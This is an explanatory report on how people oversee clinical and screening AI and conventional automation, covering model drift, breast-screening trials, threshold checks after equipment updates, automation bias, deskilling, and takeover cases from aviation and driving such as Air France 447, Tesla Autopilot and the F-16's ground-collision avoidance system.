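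Slow drift is even less likely to prompt a complaint. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Over a decade, that decline is too gradual for anyone on the ward to notice. Retraining can help with such drift, but it is a poor emergency measure. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (2024), which tested models at a German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change, so developers could adjust the models only in retrospect.

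The most direct way to check alerts is to compare them with what happened to the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues show why this is difficult in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had adopted the new version of the Epic model. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one in all four, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

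Those accuracy figures may also be too high. The researchers counted a patient as a sepsis case only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case the model got right. This could mask some of the errors of a model that had drifted. The researchers found no change in overall sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely, but they write that drift caused by clinicians' changing behaviour has "no standard solution".

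One remedy is to run a model silently for a while, so that its alerts can't influence anyone. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a hospital starts to use a model in a new setting. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but could not, because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. Michigan could return to unaided judgement in April 2020, when its model rarely found a case that staff had missed. A hospital whose staff have come to rely on a better model may find it harder to switch off. It can find out how much harder only by trying, for instance by pausing alerts on one ward on a quiet day with extra staff at hand. As of August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

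## AI readers in cancer screening

Unusually large studies of breast screening have examined what happens when an AI joins a task that two people used to share. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI, and a German study followed more than 460,000 in routine care. Other studies have tested the effects of changing the X-ray equipment, deliberately introducing wrong suggestions, or removing the AI after it had been in use.

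In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this double reading works in Germany. The radiologists read the images independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

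Reading screening mammograms is repetitive, since only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Between 2011 and 2016, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, tend to be more aggressive.

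### Three ways to add an AI

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What radiologists read | Studied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one reader | Flags suspicious images on its own | One radiologist reads every image | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden |
| Sort by risk | Scores every image and marks suspicious areas | One radiologist reads most images, and two read those with the highest score | MASAI, Sweden |
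| "Normal" label and warning | Labels clearly normal images, and warns a reader who dismisses a highly suspicious one | Two radiologists read every image | PRAIM, Germany |

Replacing one reader with the AI keeps the judgements independent. Sorting by risk resembles deferral, except that a person still looks at every image and the AI's score determines only whether a second person does too. In the third arrangement, the label serves as advice and the warning as a machine safety net. All three compare the AI's score with a fixed threshold instead of using a trained hand-over rule.

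In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each read the same images, and the radiologists could not see the AI's results. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than the two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Because both pairs read images of the same women, differences between groups of women can't explain these results. But every radiologist still had a human colleague reading the same image, so the study can't show whether radiologists would become more or less careful with an AI as their only partner.

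### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

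| | AI-supported | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and detected 29% more cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should differ only in how radiologists read their images, so the rise in detection is strong evidence that the new method finds more cancers. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from the effect of its marks on the images.

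The last row comes from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The team had decided in advance to accept any result that ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and this one narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that dropping the second reader for most images did not lead to many more missed cancers. The university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not establish that AI reduced them.

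Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same specificity of 98.5%. The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, though two random groups of this size should develop about the same number. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared later. The other 65 all raise the sensitivity figure, but some may be due to chance, and some were probably cancers that ordinary screening would have found at the next visit. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more optimistic. The panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this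 as a sign of real benefit.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Each of the 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI maker's viewing software, so the study did not assign women to groups. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software.

The AI labelled 57% of all examinations "normal" in the list of work, before a radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious images, the software did nothing at first. The radiologist read the image unaided, and only if she dismissed it did a warning appear, showing the suspicious area and asking her to reconsider. In the AI group, this went as follows:

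| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Read with AI support | 260,739 |
| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A reader dismissed them and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| The reader accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one warning in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and those 204 cancers were 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim may be slightly too strong, since a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some. Readers rejected 1,156 warnings, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

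After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, a difference of 17.6%. Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could choose which software to use. Some read the "normal" images in the AI viewer and then returned to their old software for the harder ones, partly because it could enlarge all four views together. The comparison group therefore received a disproportionately large share of the cancers.

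Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. After adjustment, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls than the other group. The researchers gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal. A simulation and a test with a sham intervention both supported this method. But it would not account for a radiologist switching software because an image looked odd to her. Randomisation protects MASAI from this problem. PRAIM's strength is that it shows the AI at work with many radiologists and five makes of equipment.

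Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM did not measure the total saving in work, but radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under deferral, with nobody reading the images labelled normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. However, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the images that nobody would have read under deferral.

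### A software update on the X-ray machine

A mammography machine's software turns X-ray measurements into the image that people read, so a software update can change the AI's input even when the breast and the correct answer stay the same.

Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran a commercial AI on 55,916 screenings from 2016 to 2019. With the vendor's preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% radiologists had recalled. The vendor had not previously evaluated the AI on the model of machine used for these screenings.

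The vendor then set a new threshold using local images, but the AI's recall rate later jumped suddenly on four machines, each on a different date. Although nobody had updated the AI, the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First radiologist | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

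The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a set threshold. The upgrade raised the scores, so that many more healthy women reached the unchanged threshold. To keep the recall rate steady, the vendor had to use a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones. With these thresholds, the AI recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first radiologist recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%.

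If the AI had replaced a reader, the upgrade would have sent about three times as many of its flags to the consensus conference. If it had sorted images by risk, more of them would have needed a second reader, removing much of the saving in work. Staff would notice either change within weeks. A shift that lowers the scores is more dangerous because staff can mistake it for a month with few suspicious images. Images showing cancer then get only one reader or are labelled "normal".

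### When a new threshold is not enough

Scores that are too low are a real possibility. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three types of machine. This AI scores images up to 100. The researchers compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate one for each machine:

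| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Cancers the AI flagged, single threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers the AI flagged, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Cancers caught by two radiologists without AI | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

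Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged images by almost a third overall, but on the Philips machine they recovered only part of the loss. Moving a threshold works well if a machine shifts all the scores together, because the cancers still rank above the healthy images. It doesn't help if the ranking itself has become worse. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI had trained on too few Philips images, and they conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on certain machines. The Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which probably makes the thresholds look more effective than they are.

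The licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference. A radiologist reading images from several machines in one session could easily find a score of 28 reassuring, even though half of the cancers found at screening on the Philips machine scored 28 or lower.

Even after a large test on stored images, a screening AI needs to be checked again when it goes into live use or is updated. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the team then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold. Updating an AI can also change its scores. In Norwegian data, a newer version of the AI used in the MASAI trial gave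 93.5% of screen-detected cancers the top score, compared with 87.1% for an older version. That is an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader.

Changes in the image can also affect radiologists. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven settings and properties of the X-ray, such as exposure and compression force. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that these affected both the AI and the radiologists. In Scotland, though, the first radiologist's performance stayed about the same after the upgrade that roughly tripled the AI's recall rate.

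### Checking thresholds locally

A programme can guard against such shifts with a routine like this:

1. Before the AI affects any decision, run it on recent local images with known outcomes, separately for each type of machine and version of its software.
2. Choose a threshold for each, or leave the AI off on machines where it ranks cancers badly.
3. Every month, compare the share of images the AI flags on each machine with that machine's usual share.
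4. Repeat the first two steps after any update to the machine or the AI.

The monthly share can be calculated without diagnoses, so it can reveal a jump like the Scottish one almost immediately. Checking how many cancers the AI misses takes far longer. In the Scottish study, the vendor used 200 confirmed cancers to set its first local threshold and received 35 more when it set separate thresholds for the two software versions. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 200 takes about 33,000 screenings, or more than a year at a typical PRAIM site. Interval cancers take about another two years to appear. Small centres therefore need a national pool of images, or at least images from colleagues with the same machines.

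### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

A well-set threshold still leaves some wrong suggestions for the radiologist to catch. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a category of suspicion that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the categories themselves and made some of them wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that when the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

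A wrong category doesn't always change what happens to the patient, and the radiologists saw wrong suggestions far more often than they would in a working clinic. The drop is still large for specialists in their own field. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans in which experience gave more protection. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, though that figure comes from only 30 readings.

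PRAIM's warning avoids much of this problem by appearing after the radiologist's own verdict. Readers rejected more than half of the warnings they saw, so they weren't simply obeying them. The "normal" label appears before the verdict and may affect readers differently. Among examinations labelled "normal", radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group, where they read without the AI viewer. Perhaps the label made them less watchful. But these rates come from 20 and 25 cancers, and a radiologist who doubted a label may have switched to the other software to look more closely. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with a "normal" label, which counts against the idea that they accepted the label without checking.

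### Doctors' unaided skill after working with AI

Dratsch and colleagues measured the immediate effect of a wrong suggestion. Working with an AI for months might also weaken a person's ability to work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

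Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The later examinations also didn't use AI, so the software's mistakes can't explain the fall.

Other changes might explain the drop. The study was observational, and it compared different patients in different months. If the clinics became busier, or if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have dropped even if the doctors' skill had not. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they had no comparison group of clinics that had never introduced AI. The study also doesn't show whether doctors lost skill or changed their habits. Doctors who know that software will help with the next patient may search less actively when they examine this one without it. An earlier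 experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on.

The closest attempt at a replication found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

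| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss may occur during use and fade afterwards. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, which suggests that they had never relied on it much.

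The Norwegian result is limited evidence of safety. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, although ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors.

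It remains uncertain how often doctors lose skill from using AI, but the loss matters mainly when the AI fails. In an invented example, a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients alone and in 32 with AI. After a year, she finds them in 22 alone and 31 with AI. The clinic's records show only the drop from 32 to 31, which nobody would investigate. If the software then goes wrong or has to be switched off, she finds adenomas in 22 of every 100 patients, rather than the 28 she found alone a year earlier.

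Breast screening would face the same problem after a bad equipment update. The obvious response is to turn off the AI and go back to having two radiologists read each mammogram unaided, which requires enough people who can still read well alone. If a programme cuts its radiologists in proportion to the 44% reduction in reading workload found in MASAI, returning to double reading means 79% more work for those who remain. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening, so those regions now face decisions about staffing and about practice without AI.

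PRAIM's design makes it possible to check whether radiologists' skill is fading without switching off the AI. The software records the radiologist's first verdict before it shows a warning. Radiologists at first dismissed 56% of the images that the AI rated highly suspicious. If that share rose, they might be missing more cancers, or the AI might be flagging more healthy women after an update. Counting only the images that turned out to show cancer would help distinguish between these explanations.

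## Pilots and drivers who must take over from automation

In supervision with takeover, the machine is already flying the aircraft or driving the car when it fails, so the person has to use a faded skill at once. A radiologist whose unaided skill has faded can still spend longer on the next image. Most of the evidence on supervision with takeover comes from conventional automation, which follows rules engineers wrote rather than learning from data. This evidence is relevant to AI because the person still has to supervise the machine and take over when it fails.

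### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the job of taking over from automation, deals mainly with industrial plants but includes some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

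Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of monitoring the automation, the experienced operator may overshoot too. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own clumsy correction. Since a takeover usually means something is wrong, she also needs more skill than usual.

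Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to understand what the process is currently doing, and some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm lacks this understanding and must decide with very little information.

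Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

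She recommended some manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice in a simulator. Operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults in a simulator, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training, though this is hard to justify to managers who bought the system to save on staff.

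Bainbridge was not against automation. She cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but the autopilot improved overall control in a busy cockpit simulator. Her argument draws on scattered studies, and she did not measure how much skill people lose or how quickly.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot was conventional automation, without machine learning. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

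The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m. (UTC), and two copilots remained. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. |
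| 2:10:16 | 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The flying pilot makes large, rapid corrections and raises the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
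| 2:11:42 | 97 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A pilot must lower the nose to recover, but the pilot at the controls mostly held it up. BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall and never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it.

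The crew came close to correcting the problem early. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, and 44 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the wing's angle to the air was slightly under 5 degrees. Two seconds later, the continuous stall warning began, and he pulled up again.

The warning then became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the wing's angle passed 40 degrees and the recorded speeds became invalid. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

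Bainbridge's account fits much of this. The flying pilot had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings, so his flying hours are a poor measure of how much he had practised flying by hand. The captain returned when the aircraft was already in a stall and had not seen it begin. But all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings in roughly the previous year, so lack of training can't be the whole explanation. BEA also examined other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on the same family of aircraft, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. One accident can't show whether a crew with more manual practice would have recovered. BEA's 41 recommendations covered cockpit design, simulators and certification as well as the pilots' skills.

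### The lumberjack effect

Experiments can test Bainbridge's idea by varying how much automation people have and then making it fail. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked systems by "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes over more of the work or a later stage of it. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

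For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if every step up in automation comes with a better result, −1 if every step up comes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no pattern. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. People also tended to lose track of what the system was doing as automation increased, though less consistently. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

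The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that covered this change, the average rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure apparently comes from only two of the six, since the others did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. Automated analysis can still mislead people, as a risk percentage alone did in the nurses' experiment.

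The meta-analysis is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so it doesn't measure how much worse people did. Only nine experiments tested a return to manual work, and five of those found the predicted decline. Most participants were students.

### Nuclear operators who did not show the effect

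In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator of a power plant control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Operators were more aware of the situation when they had more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not predict how people will perform in complex systems.

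Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, welcomed the use of real operators but rejected the conclusion. Their main objection was that the experimenters made a valve in the plant fail while the automation, which guided operators through test procedures, kept working. A working system that helps people manage faults might well improve how they handle a faulty valve.

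Wickens and colleagues raise four other objections:

- The test of awareness asked which plant measurements mattered, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" rose with automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
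- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objections about the valve and the missing routine measure are strong, but they show only that the nuclear experiment was a poor test of the effect. The reply provides no new evidence that the effect occurs among experts doing complex work, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call that question open.

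In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain. They use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. The definition matters when designing experiments. On Air France 447, the first fault was in the sensors, and the autopilot then disconnected. An experiment that only switches off an autopilot would reproduce the handover but leave out the false speed readings, which made the handover much harder.

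### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Real accidents combine faults in ways that a laboratory can't easily copy. Mike Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and traced how automation helped or hindered the crews. Woods summarises their findings in his slides.

Automation problems can speed up a situation that was already hard to follow, or arise in a busy phase of flight, when the crew has less time than it expects. When the automation's settings are hard to change, transfers of control can become "bumpy, large, and late". Crews may also be unsure which functions they control after an automatic change that is hidden or poorly announced.

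An automated system may compensate for another system's misbehaviour, hiding the fault as Bainbridge described, until the aircraft is in an unusual state from which the crew finds it harder to recover. An automatic safeguard can also miss a problem and delay the diagnosis, or raise a false alert that leads the crew to do the wrong thing. In some cases, automation counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix the situation.

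Flight crews played a central part in resolving these problems by switching off parts of the automation or changing how the parts worked together. Crews therefore need to practise managing partial automation as well as flying entirely by hand. The summary describes how automation hindered crews much more specifically than how it helped them. Eighteen events that went wrong also can't show how often automation prevents trouble, because flights on which it does so are rarely investigated.

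### Tesla drivers

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot are in the same position. The software, which uses machine learning to interpret camera images, steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before the crash.

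One second of warning is far too little for a driver to stop at highway speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres. The driver therefore has to notice the problem about 100 metres away, or 3.4 seconds before reaching it at full speed. Eight seconds would be enough for someone watching the road. With only one second, the driver has to detect the software's mistake before any warning appears.

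NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 211 of the 467 relevant crashes it identified, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks through a software update. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had also crashed.

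These investigations began with crashes, so they can't show how often drivers stop paying attention or whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Experiments have not settled how partial automation affects attention either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

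Even with a stall warning and more than four minutes to respond, the pilots of Air France 447 did not understand what was happening. Many of the drivers in the crashes would have understood the danger immediately if they had been looking, so better alerts could help drivers.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. The same reasoning supports a machine safety net that guards against the person's failures and acts only when the person has almost run out of time.

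The US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighter jets with such a system in 2014, called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System). Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground in a working aircraft because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The system works roughly as follows:

1. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain, using the aircraft's position, speed and direction.
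2. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always similar: roll the wings level, then pull up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with the terrain below, plus a safety margin.
4. As long as the path clears the terrain, it leaves the controls alone.
5. When the path is about to touch the margin and the pilot has still not acted, it takes control, flies the recovery and hands the aircraft back. The pilot can override it.

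A simplified calculation shows why the system has no fixed trigger height. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at speed v and angle γ loses about v²(1 − cos γ) / a in height, where a is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, after gravity. Suppose the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, needs one second to roll level and has a margin of 60 metres.

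| | 30-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost while rolling level | 125 m | 217 m |
| Height lost while pulling up | 214 m | 797 m |
| Margin | 60 m | 60 m |
| Height at which recovery must start | about 400 m | about 1,070 m |

At 1,000 metres above flat ground, the system would already have acted in the steeper dive but would wait almost five more seconds in the shallower one. It has to act this late because fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. A system that stepped in early would interrupt normal flying so often that pilots would want to switch it off.

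In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up before the student had regained control. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are easier to count than most safety benefits because the aircraft records where it was heading when the system acted.

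The system protects against collisions with mapped terrain. It does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, and its map may not include every tower. It works only if the aircraft's position is known and the aircraft can fly the recovery, which rules out many stalls and some mechanical failures. A pull-up would have been the wrong response on Air France 447, where the nose was already too high.

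### Why late, narrow intervention is less exposed to shifts

Auto GCAS has to predict only a few seconds of flight, and the physics of flight stays the same when the mission, the pilot or the enemy changes. It relies on a few measurements, a map and the aircraft's ability to turn, and engineers can test each of these separately. A model that predicts illness or interprets a street scene depends on many patterns that can shift.

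The division of work also helps because the pilot routinely flies the aircraft and so keeps using the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. If the safety net fails to act, the pilot is in the same danger as without it, whereas an autopilot failure requires someone who was not flying to take over. This advantage shrinks if pilots take more risks because they expect the machine to rescue them.

Restricting automation to narrow conditions protects people only if the machine measures those conditions correctly. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high. The software was meant to intervene only under limited conditions, but it intervened when the aircraft were in no danger of stalling and continued after the pilots resisted. Designers therefore have to limit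 the damage a wrong intervention can do as carefully as they limit when the software can intervene.

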